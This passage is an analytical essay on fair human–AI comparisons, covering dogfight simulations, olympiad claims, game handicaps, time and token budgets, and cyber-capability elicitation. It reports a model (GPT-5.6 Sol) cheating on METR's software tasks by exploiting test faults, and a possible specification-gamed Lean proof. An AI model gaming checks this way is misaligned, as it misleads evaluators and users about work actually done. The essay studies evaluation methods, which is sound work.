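All three questions have awkward answers for the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in August 2020. AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other at close range. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot, call sign Banger, in all five of their fights, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

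Against the other agents, Heron's agent would turn straight towards its opponent, fire its gun as the two aircraft closed, and veer away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* (2020) reports that the agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. American pilots are not allowed to do this in training. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) generally requires fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart. An attacker within 45 degrees of the target's nose must also stop any gun attack once the two aircraft are less than 9,000 feet apart.

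Heron's agent several times made a head-on gun shot that a Navy squadron commander considers low-probability for a person. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, he explains that two aircraft meeting head-on are in gun range for about three seconds, during which the pilot has to aim, fire and avoid a collision.

It is unclear whether DARPA would have ruled this tactic out. The simulation counted the shots, and DARPA called the trials a phenomenal success. But Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, warned that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact", as Verdict reported.

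The answer is clearer given the purpose of the trials, which prepared for a larger programme meant to build pilots' trust in AI. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by one of the competing teams, explains that the programme began with dogfights because pilots must master them before more complicated missions. DARPA hoped that an AI would eventually handle the dogfighting while a pilot in the same aircraft concentrated on wider strategy. That pilot would presumably object if the AI flew within 100 feet of an enemy aircraft that might explode.

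Heron's agent scored 213 kills against other agents and died 16 times. If every fight ended in a kill or a death, it died in about 7% of them. That rate can be acceptable in training that treats a death as just one lost game, but not to a pilot. The tactic makes more sense for an aircraft with nobody on board, and one expert interviewed by the Center for Public Integrity suggested using AI-flown aircraft to draw fire away from human pilots. So the same manoeuvre could be an exploit in a piloted aircraft but a legitimate tactic in an uncrewed one.

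The training rules would forbid a human pilot from making head-on gun attacks, mainly because real aircraft can collide. This reason doesn't apply in a simulator, so the rule alone doesn't make the attack cheating. But the rule did put Banger at a disadvantage, because pilots who aren't allowed to practise these attacks have little experience of making or defending against them.

The attack doesn't fully explain the 5–0 score either. Banger had watched the earlier fights and avoided a quick defeat by using evasive manoeuvres, but he still lost without firing a shot. The last fight included a long turning contest close to the minimum altitude. The Navy commander was impressed by how efficiently the agent managed its speed and height, which sounds much more like the basic skill DARPA wanted to test.

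The agent had perfect information throughout, which complicates even this evidence. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that Heron's own representative said the way the contest was run put the human at a disadvantage. But the simulator spared Banger the physical strain of turning at nine times the force of gravity.

AI agents later flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, in dogfights with safety pilots on board who could switch the AI off. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights. This is better evidence for trusting such a system than any number of simulated kills, because a tactic that ignored the risk of collision would have alarmed the pilots.

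### Three values for one model

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

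| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows why the choice of how to score cheating has such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It cheats in five runs, and in the other five it solves the task twice and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task therefore falls within the model's 50% time horizon only if cheating counts as success.

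On all three questions, this counts as an exploit. METR did not intend the model to exploit faults in the test. A person who did the same in a programming exam would be breaking the rules. The result also no longer serves its purpose, because the length of a task reflects how long a person needs to do the work, and the model avoided that work.

If a model cheats on a task, evaluators can't tell from that alone whether it could have solved the task honestly. A student who copies an answer may have been able to work it out. Counting every such run as a failure could therefore underestimate the model's competence, and counting them all as successes could overestimate it.

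Discarding runs in which the model cheated avoids bias only if cheating is unrelated to how well the model would otherwise have done. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look too capable. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which were already scarce. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

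METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had supplied those scores and had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

11.3 hours is probably the most useful of these values for deciding how long a task to give the model unsupervised. A company that wants working software gains nothing from code that merely passes its checks, whether or not the model could have written better code. But 11.3 hours may be much too low as an estimate of the most the model could do. A cleaner approach would be to fix the faults, state the rules more clearly and run the tasks again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

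Finding a fault in a test also takes skill. Someone testing whether a model can discover security weaknesses might want to measure similar behaviour.

### Winning by permitted means

METR's test had no opponent. In a contest between two sides, another argument against exploits applies, regardless of what anyone wants to measure. In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that limits on means are part of the definition of winning.

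Suits starts with the state of affairs that players try to bring about, such as crossing a finishing line first. He calls this the pre-lusory goal (from *ludus*, Latin for game), because someone can describe it without mentioning the game. A runner can reach it by cutting across the infield, and a boxer can put his opponent on the floor for a count of ten by shooting him. Neither has won, because winning requires using only the means that the rules permit.

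The rules of a game always exclude the most efficient means. Suits illustrates this with two travellers, Smith and Jones, going from A to C. Smith wants to hear a concert at C, so a rule against taking the quickest route, through B, seems pointless to him. Jones supports the rule because he is in a race to get from A to C without going through B. If he went through B, he would arrive sooner but would no longer be doing what he set out to do. Suits briefly defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

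The complaint that a handicap is artificial applies equally to every rule of a game. A limit on reaction speed is no stranger than the rule that a footballer may not use his hands. If xAI and T1 agreed that Grok 5 must react no faster than a person, and it reacted faster and destroyed T1's base, it would not have won the match they agreed to play.

But Suits's account doesn't show that a contest needs human-like limits. The rules decide which means are allowed, so if both sides accept a match without a speed limit, a machine that wins through speed has won. A player who complains only afterwards is asking for different rules. Suits does warn that a game can fail if its rules are too loose and become impossible if they are too tight. If the old rules worked only because human players were slow, designers have a reason to add a limit when machines start to play.

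### What opponents are owed

Suits also requires players to show "the knowing acceptance of constitutive rules" so that the game can take place. Constitutive rules are the ones that exclude the more efficient means. A game-playing program probably doesn't accept rules in this sense, but its human opponent can. Suits was writing about people, but his requirement suggests that a human opponent should know what sort of contest it is, including whether the other side is a machine and what limits the machine has.

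Opponents who know they are facing a machine can also look for its weaknesses, as DeepMind's testers did with its capture-the-flag agents. But testers who always tell opponents this don't find out how the machine does against people playing normally.

DeepMind had AlphaStar play anonymously against people who had opted in, which seems a reasonable compromise. Those players had accepted the general arrangement in advance, and DeepMind could still observe ordinary play. Players who had never opted in would have had a much stronger complaint, especially if they had lost ranking points.

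Human opponents also have a claim to comparable information. A developer may have thousands of recorded games by human professionals, while the professionals have never seen the machine play. Kasparov objected to this before playing Deep Blue, whereas Banger could at least watch Heron's earlier fights.

None of this entitles anyone to an even chance of winning. A hopeless match is still fair if the weaker player knows the terms and accepts them, as amateurs do when they play a chess grandmaster for fun.

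### Olympiad problems under other conditions

Countries send teams of six high-school students to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where the students compete individually. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper, and they may not communicate with each other. Each problem is worth seven points, and in 2025 a gold medal required 35 out of 42.

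In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its systems had reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. The proofs were correct, but a student who took that long would have exceeded the contest's time limit and received no credit.

The 2025 claims involved conditions much closer to the students'. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said in an announcement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that an experimental model had worked in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or internet access. It scored 35 points. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that a Google model got the same score by solving the same five problems.

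Giving an AI system the same time limit as human contestants does not necessarily limit it to the same amount of work. A company can run 1,000 copies of a model at once, so it could do 4,500 hours of computation in four and a half hours. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* explains that models often generate several solutions and select the strongest. It compares this to several students working separately and submitting only their best solution.

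The olympiad's rules would forbid a group of students to pool their attempts and submit the best one, but they allow a single student to try several approaches and hand in the best. It is hard to say which of these a model's parallel attempts resemble. Nobody needed a rule about whether a thousand copies count as one contestant or a thousand, because people can't copy themselves.

In July 2025, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an olympiad gold medallist, used the contest to argue that people shouldn't treat a task as simply within or beyond the ability of current AI. He said that what a tool can do may vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it receives and with how people report the results. The effect of the harness on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is a later example.

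The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, reported that Tao was concerned about comparing the models' and students' performance without a controlled test method. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, said the organisers could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had been involved, and whether the results were reproducible.

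One of the contest's graders argued in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of "officially graded" solutions were misleading at best, because consulting a few individual graders is very different from marking through channels that all the responsible officials have endorsed. The grader also warned that the exam changes too much from year to year for an exact comparison of the 2024 and 2025 models.

These objections concern the word "gold" and do not show that the models' proofs were wrong. A medal compares contestants under shared rules, so a company that uses the word should tell the students what conditions its model worked under. The three-day solutions of 2024 were at least easy to interpret because DeepMind stated how long they took. A result reveals more about a model's ability if the model followed the same rules as the students, but outsiders need a way to check that it did.

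By 2026, the companies' most striking claims in mathematics had moved from olympiad problems, which have known answers, to questions that nobody had answered.

### A proof counts however someone found it

In research, mathematicians are in Smith's position. They want to get to C, and they have no reason to avoid a quicker route. If a machine finds a correct proof by reading every paper in the field and trying a million approaches, the theorem is just as true as if a student had found it with a pencil. Tao, for example, cares about conditions in the contest and also uses the tools in his research. *Terence Tao*, an article on OpenAI's own site, reports that he uses ChatGPT to generate code and images for his work and considers current models "ready for primetime".

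On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, organised into 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, which used on average about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro does in three hours of thinking. Mathematicians can judge the proofs by whether they are correct, without asking whether using that much computing was fair.

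Many of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released remain unconfirmed. The company withdrew three within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

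By late November, about 42% of the main results had versions in Lean that a computer could check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the majority that had no Lean version.

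A proof can pass Lean's checks and still miss the purpose, because Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Somebody still has to check that this is the statement mathematicians care about. In September, OpenAI released a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thought the code probably did contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

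A later dispute looks more like specification gaming. OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem, this one from physics. After the Lean code came out, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, a harsh critic of the announcement, argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof established only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. If he is right, the computer checked a valid proof of an easier result than the one people wanted.

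Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. An unreadable proof settles the question if it is correct, but it gives other mathematicians little to build on.

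How a proof was found can matter even if the proof is correct. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. If the allegation were true, the theorem would still hold, but the two mathematicians would deserve part of the credit. Researchers owe one another that credit regardless of a machine's speed or memory.

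The conditions matter again when someone uses the proofs to judge the model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts were the results OpenAI considered significant enough to publish. Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but this is not a success rate, since a group can contain several results and OpenAI may have left out correct solutions it found uninteresting. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody can work out how good the model is at mathematics, though a mathematician can still use one of the theorems.

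## The objection that human limits are arbitrary

People usually take about a quarter of a second to react because of how their nerves work, and nothing about StarCraft or League of Legends makes that the right speed for testing strategy. If people reacted twice as fast, testers would presumably hold AI systems to an eighth of a second, even though they were studying the same skill.

Critics can give three reasons for calling human limits arbitrary. First, people differ, so someone has to decide whose limits count. Second, making humans and AI systems equal in one ability exposes a difference in another, and there is no obvious place to stop. Third, the best strategy depends on a player's abilities, so slowing a system down may change which strategy is best for it.

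### Whose limits?

"Human level" doesn't mean much until someone has chosen the people, their training and the conditions they work under. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can replicate machine-learning research, required many such choices. The researchers recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, and gave them papers they felt confident about replicating. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best of the three carried on. The participants worked part-time and could use ChatGPT. Their recorded hours included time when their experiments were running overnight.

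The "expert" in the results is therefore the best of three specialists, with help from ChatGPT, while the score for OpenAI's o1 model is an average over three runs. An average specialist without ChatGPT would probably have done worse, which would have made o1 look better. None of these choices seems unreasonable, but someone who reads only that people beat o1 won't know about them.

A handicap requires someone to choose a value for every limit. Professional StarCraft players usually peak at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, so any cap in that range is human-like. Combining several limits makes the problem worse. If a tester takes the reaction time of the quickest professional, the aim of the most accurate one and the stamina of a third, a machine could stay within all three limits and still have a better set of abilities than anyone who has ever played.

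### Comparing machines with an idealised person

People also tend to overrate themselves. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls one form of this bias anthropofabulation, which means judging animals or machines by a human standard while exaggerating how well people meet it. Some comparisons between humans and chimpanzees went wrong in this way. Researchers tested the humans on a familiar caregiver's lap and the chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, and sceptics overlooked how much being on a lap might have helped the humans.

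Buckner thinks critics of neural networks make a similar mistake when they complain about how much data the networks need, because it is easy to undercount human experience. AlphaGo learned from 160,000 recorded games and then from over 100 million games against itself, whereas Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner's earlier draft of the argument, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, considers an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes. Common sense might count this as one example, but human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner suggests a fair count would be tens of thousands.

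I think this warning is right, but the count is too generous. Successive glimpses of one toy are nearly identical, so thousands of them probably provide much less information than photographs of thousands of different objects. The correction also changes the comparison in Go very little, because AlphaGo played at least 2,000 games for each one that Lee could have played, and each of its games contained many positions too.

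Buckner also defends machines that exploit a badly designed reward. In the video game Fallout 4, players could earn a little experience by building a copper statue, and could exploit this by building and dismantling tens of thousands of statues for twelve hours straight. Buckner points out that the designers respond by changing the game's rewards, and nobody concludes that the players are incapable of real learning.

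This comparison seems to help the case for handicaps, because a cap on clicking is that kind of repair. It removes the reward for inhumanly fast control without implying that an agent was stupid to use that speed.

Overestimating how well people score makes a machine look worse by comparison, but overestimating how fast people are loosens the cap on the machine's speed and leaves it with an advantage that people don't have. DeepMind's first cap on AlphaStar was too loose for this reason.

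### When the same conditions are not equally hard

Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias. Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing methods unlike our own. Auxiliary oversight is assuming that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure.

One of their examples is a dispute about letter puzzles. If ABC changes to ABE, for instance, then MNO should change to MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting places along an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. People have to keep count too,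 but they may be able to look back at the alphabet on the page. The counting was therefore probably a much bigger obstacle for the models, even though the puzzle was the same for both.

Limiting how much a model can compute causes a similar problem. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its answer by repeating an internal calculation. It had to complete a sentence about someone putting glow sticks in jars who needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it correctly favoured "glow sticks". Nobody knows how many repetitions correspond to a human thought, so a tester who set a "human-like" cap could make the model look competent or incompetent by choosing the number.

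Millière and Rathkopf also warn against defining a skill to include the human way of doing it. A machine would then lack the skill by definition, whatever experiments showed. Someone who defines strategy as planning at the speed of human nerves makes this mistake, but someone who slows a machine down to find out how well it plans does not.

Their argument is only about assessing models. They explicitly set aside whether designers should give models human-like capacities, so a developer could accept everything they say and still have good reasons to build a system with human-like limits.

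### No obvious place to stop

Capping AlphaStar's clicks left it with excellent aim, and making its aim worse would have left it with perfect eyesight. Similarly, Mike Cook observed that OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, even with reactions of 200 milliseconds, interrupted spells and coordinated powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. Canaan and colleagues also cite a Motherboard article that compared the agents to a team with telepathy and programmable mice, which tournaments had disqualified human players for using. Even an agent that played from the screen image could judge more accurately than a person whether an enemy was within range of a spell.

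Canaan and colleagues take this reasoning to its extreme in both directions. In one direction, a tester tries to help the human player by lending them opening tables and spare boards. Some philosophers count such aids as part of the mind that uses them, so there is no obvious reason not to lend the player the whole program. The same algorithm would then choose every move on both sides.

Taking techniques away from the machine leads to an equally absurd result. Anyone can describe what a program does as following written instructions, so if "mere calculation" doesn't count, no machine could ever show that it had mastered a game.

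These are good reasons not to aim for complete equality, but they don't make all limits equally arbitrary. Boxing officials could move the boundary between two weight classes by a kilogram without doing much harm, and it would still be unfair to match a flyweight with a heavyweight.

A tester can also check whether another limit would make much difference. Suppose a cap on speed cuts a system's win rate from 90% to 60%, and then adding human-like errors of aim cuts it only to 58%. The system probably wasn't winning many games through better aim, so the tester can reasonably ignore it. This check can fail if two advantages make up for each other, because removing either one alone might change very little even though removing both would change a lot.

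### A slower agent plays a different game

The hardest version of the objection to answer is that skill and speed may be inseparable. In a hypothetical strategy game, players can either raid the opponent constantly with small groups or build one large army and attack late. Raiding requires fast control of many units at once. The table gives an agent's chance of winning against a fixed opponent.

| Actions per minute available | Raiding | Building | Better choice |
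|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 55% | Building |
| 200 | 45% | 60% | Building |
| 400 | 75% | 65% | Raiding |
| 800 | 95% | 68% | Raiding |

If the win rates change steadily between the rows, the better choice switches at 320 actions a minute. Raiding is the correct strategy for an agent that can take 800 actions a minute, and a brilliant human strategist with equally fast hands would choose it too.

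Now suppose the tester caps the agent at 200. It wins 45% of its games if it keeps raiding, or 60% if it has also learned to build. Both figures fairly measure how well it plays the slower game, but they don't show how well it chose its strategy in the faster one.

The table also contradicts the two-factor model's assumption that the gaps in strategy and speed simply add up. Going from 100 to 800 actions raises the chance of winning by 75 percentage points for an agent that raids but by only 13 for one that builds, so there is no single speed advantage for the tester to subtract.

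The problem is worst when the cap is low enough to change the agent's best strategy. This agent would lose 20 percentage points under a cap of 400, but raiding would still be its best choice. Under a cap of 300, it would need a different strategy.

The best method for solving a Rubik's cube depends on the solver's resources. Any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions come from an enormous lookup table. The fastest people need about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work in stages, such as completing one side first. Working in stages makes the problem manageable for a solver without the table, but is just a slower method for a solver that has it. Limiting a machine's memory would therefore test a different method, and perhaps a more interesting one.

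### Limits that shaped human intelligence

This example comes from Griffiths's *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He argues that much of what people recognise as human intelligence exists because of human limits, and discusses three of them.

People have little time to learn, so they need good built-in assumptions that let them learn from a few examples. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. A lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience, while the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take over 5,000 years to read aloud without a break.

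People also have only one brain each, so they can't add computing power when a problem gets harder. Instead, they break the problem into parts and reuse old solutions. Go experts have found some AI moves alien because they couldn't identify a goal behind them. Griffiths expects such moves from a system that can calculate far enough ahead to do without intermediate goals.

People can't copy what they know into someone else's head. Language, teaching and scientific journals all help get around this. A machine that can transfer its data directly to another machine may not need any of them.

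Griffiths uses a formula for the problem of deciding how much to think. A person chooses the computation c that gives the largest value of

V(c) − cost(c)

where V(c) is the expected value of the best action the person can find after doing that computation. To take an invented case, suppose that one, three and five seconds of thought lead to actions worth 10, 13 and 14 points, and each second costs one point. The net values are 9, 10 and 9, so it is best to stop after three seconds. If thought were free, five seconds would be best, and a longer time might be better still. Removing the limit therefore removes the problem of deciding when to stop, and with it a skill that people need all the time.

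If Griffiths is right, human limits are not arbitrary for someone who wants to study human intelligence or build something like it. He thinks machines without those limits have a different "flavor" of intelligence, and that machines should resemble people when they face the same constraints. His best example is a space probe, which has little power, a slow connection to Earth and nobody nearby to help.

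Griffiths's argument is theoretical, and he reports no new experiments. It gives only modest support to the handicaps used in games. The limits he discusses are a short life, a single brain and no way of copying thoughts, and a cap on clicks imposes none of these. Slowing down a trained agent wouldn't make it learn from fewer examples.

### Choosing a limit for a purpose

Testers can probably best answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying what the limit is for. A coach who wants strategies that people can copy should hold the agent to a speed that people can easily manage. A contest organiser needs limits that both sides accept. An employer deciding whether a machine can replace a worker will mostly want to know how well the machine does the job with all its advantages, and what it costs.

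Sometimes a system's purpose rules out a human-like limit. Buckner describes research suggesting that image-recognition networks use patterns that people can't see but that help predict the correct label. Blurring the images to the level of human eyesight could be useful in a study of human vision, but it might throw away good evidence in a system for reading medical scans.

After the AlphaStar matches, some commentators proposed choosing the limit that forced the agent to use the richest strategies, whether or not it resembled a human one. One suggested a single delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds. Extremely fast and accurate clicks aren't much use if they arrive half a second late, so the agent would have to plan further ahead. The tester also wouldn't have to set separate limits on clicks, accuracy and camera movements.

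I find this proposal attractive for research, but it replaces one judgement with another, since people disagree about which strategies are rich. Human players enriched StarCraft by finding tricks that its designers hadn't planned, so steering machines away from such tricks holds them to a different standard. A long delay also tests how well an agent predicts, as the experiments with Super Smash Bros. Melee showed.

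The tester should state the purpose before the match. Otherwise, critics can ask for a stricter limit whenever the AI wins, and developers can ask for a looser one whenever it loses. Buckner notices the same habit in arguments about whether machines show "real" or "genuine" intelligence, since critics can make these words more demanding whenever a machine passes the previous test.

### Reporting a handicap curve

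A tester who can't justify a single limit can try several and report all the results. The table gives invented win rates for two systems against the same human team.

| Added delay | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 90% | 75% |
| 100 ms | 70% | 68% |
| 200 ms | 50% | 60% |
| 300 ms | 25% | 50% |

System A matches the team when 200 milliseconds of delay are added, and System B when 300 are added. If System A already takes 50 milliseconds to respond, its total delay is then 250 milliseconds, about the average human reaction time. People who disagree about the right limit can use the same results. For example, someone who thinks 150 milliseconds is the fairest delay to add can estimate from the table that System A would win about 60% of its games.

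The curve also shows that System A is better without a delay, but System B is better at any delay above about 117 milliseconds. A single test would not reveal this, and reporting only that System A wins 90% of its games and System B wins 75% would be misleading.

The delay that produces parity is only an estimate. If the team plays System A 100 times at 200 milliseconds and wins half the games, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Shifting the whole win-rate curve up or down by that much would put parity anywhere from 150 to 240 milliseconds. A stronger human team would also change that delay, so the choice of people still matters.

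A handicap doesn't have to imitate a human limit. In chess, a stronger player can give a weaker one odds by starting the game without a pawn or a piece. Suppose an engine always beat a certain grandmaster from the normal position, usually won when it started without a pawn, and scored half the points when it started without a knight. The knight would then measure how much better the engine was, and nobody would have to decide how much calculation counts as human-like.

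But making the engine start without a knight wouldn't show where its advantage came from. It would also change how the engine should play, since a player who is a knight down should usually avoid exchanging pieces.

### When the leader changes with the limit

In two tests, AI agents did better than people at first but fell behind when both had more time. RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, found this pattern on seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, and PaperBench found it again a few months later. In PaperBench, o1 started ahead of the human experts but hardly improved after the first hour. The experts improved slowly at first, perhaps because they were reading the paper they had to replicate, but were ahead after 24 hours. The 36-hour test therefore favoured the experts, although a one-hour test would have favoured o1.

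These results are out of date, since o1 dates from 2024 and current agents can work productively for much longer. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) provide more recent curves in *OWE-Bench*, although they compare models only with each other. They gave models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with full time limits of 4 to 18 hours. They then tested six of the models at limits that started at 1/128 of the full time and doubled at each step. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of what current technology could achieve.

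| Time limit | GPT-6 Astra compared with Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/8 of full time | Astra ahead by 5 to 7 points |
| 1/4 of full time | About level |
| Full time | Fable ahead by 10 points (54.6% to 44.2%) |

Each doubling of the time limit added about 5 points to Astra's score, whereas the gains for the Claude models grew from about 2 points per doubling at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. Testing at only one limit would not have shown this difference.

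Which model leads also depends on whether the tester limits time, tokens or money. Cole and colleagues found that Astra led at every token count its runs reached. Fable did better overall by using more tokens, about 211 million per attempt to Astra's 89 million. But Astra's tokens were more expensive, and its average attempt cost $235 compared with Fable's $105. With budgets between about $0.33 and $50 per attempt, GPT-6.1 Sol did best.

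### What a curve cannot settle

A tester can plot results only for the limits they thought to vary. The curve for one limit also depends on where the tester has fixed the others, and testing limits in combination quickly becomes impractical. Four limits at five levels each make 625 combinations. At 100 games per combination, that is 62,500 games, more than any professional team would play.

Limits on time and on the number of attempts can interact. Cole and colleagues gave two models either one full-length run or two runs of half the length. With two runs, they submitted the one that did better on the examples the models could see. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average. The best way to divide the time in RE-Bench varied from agent to agent: half-hour attempts suited some, while others scored higher when they made a smaller number of attempts lasting two hours each. A total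 budget of eight hours can therefore mean several different limits, because the result depends on how the tester divides it.

Telling a model its limit can change how it behaves. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight, although it finished 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs within four hours. With the shorter limit, it often stopped after about an hour. Opus seems to plan its work around the deadline, whereas GLM-5.3 worked for just as long and scored the same whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen. The lower end of a time curve may therefore reflect how a model plans for a short deadline as well as how much it can do in that time.

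The same time limit doesn't constrain people and machines equally either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs in which the agents spent less than half their budget for using AI models. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the paper again. A person might have spent those hours improving the paper. An agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but these agents didn't seem to account for that speed. Two runs aren't much evidence, but most models in *PaperBench* also stopped early.

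*PaperBench* tested a setup that prevented models from stopping early and prompted them to work in small steps. With this setup, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, putting o1 ahead.

A curve also cannot fully separate skill from speed. In the invented strategy game, suppose one agent can only raid and a second can also build. Their win rates would be identical at 400 and 800 actions a minute, but at 100 the first would win 20% of its games and the second 55%. The curve would show that the second agent plays better at low speed, but not whether the first had failed to understand the game or had just never needed to learn how to build. To find out, the tester would have to train the first agent under the cap.

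## Safety: testing at full strength and slowing systems down

A tester who needs to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack wants to see the most it can do, and human-like limits could hide the danger. But a company that runs coding agents may want to slow them down so that its staff can check their work. Someone could sensibly test a model at full strength and still slow it down in use.

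### Why evaluators remove limits

A system that fails a test under a cap may still have the skill being tested. In a game, the worst result is that people underrate a program. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer or government may wrongly conclude that a model is safe, and an attacker who later uses the model won't keep to the tester's limits. Evaluators therefore put a lot of work into elicitation, which means using tools, prompts, repeated attempts and a large computing budget to draw out the most a model can do.

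The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the company Irregular on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study of how much the token budget matters. Models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Before November 2025, a larger budget had rarely made much difference, because models tended to lose track of what they were doing or fail to recover from mistakes.

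Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, the model would succeed about 18% of the time with 10 million tokens. If a government had decided to act when a model reached 20%, a test at 10 million tokens would not have led it to act, even though the model might reach 30% with a larger budget.

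A fixed budget also affects long tasks more than short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1

A task that takes a person ten times as long takes a model five to ten times as many tokens. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. These horizons are measured at 80% success, instead of METR's 50%. The 14-hour figure is presumably an extrapolation, since AISI had earlier said its longest task was 12 hours.

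### One simulated network at different budgets

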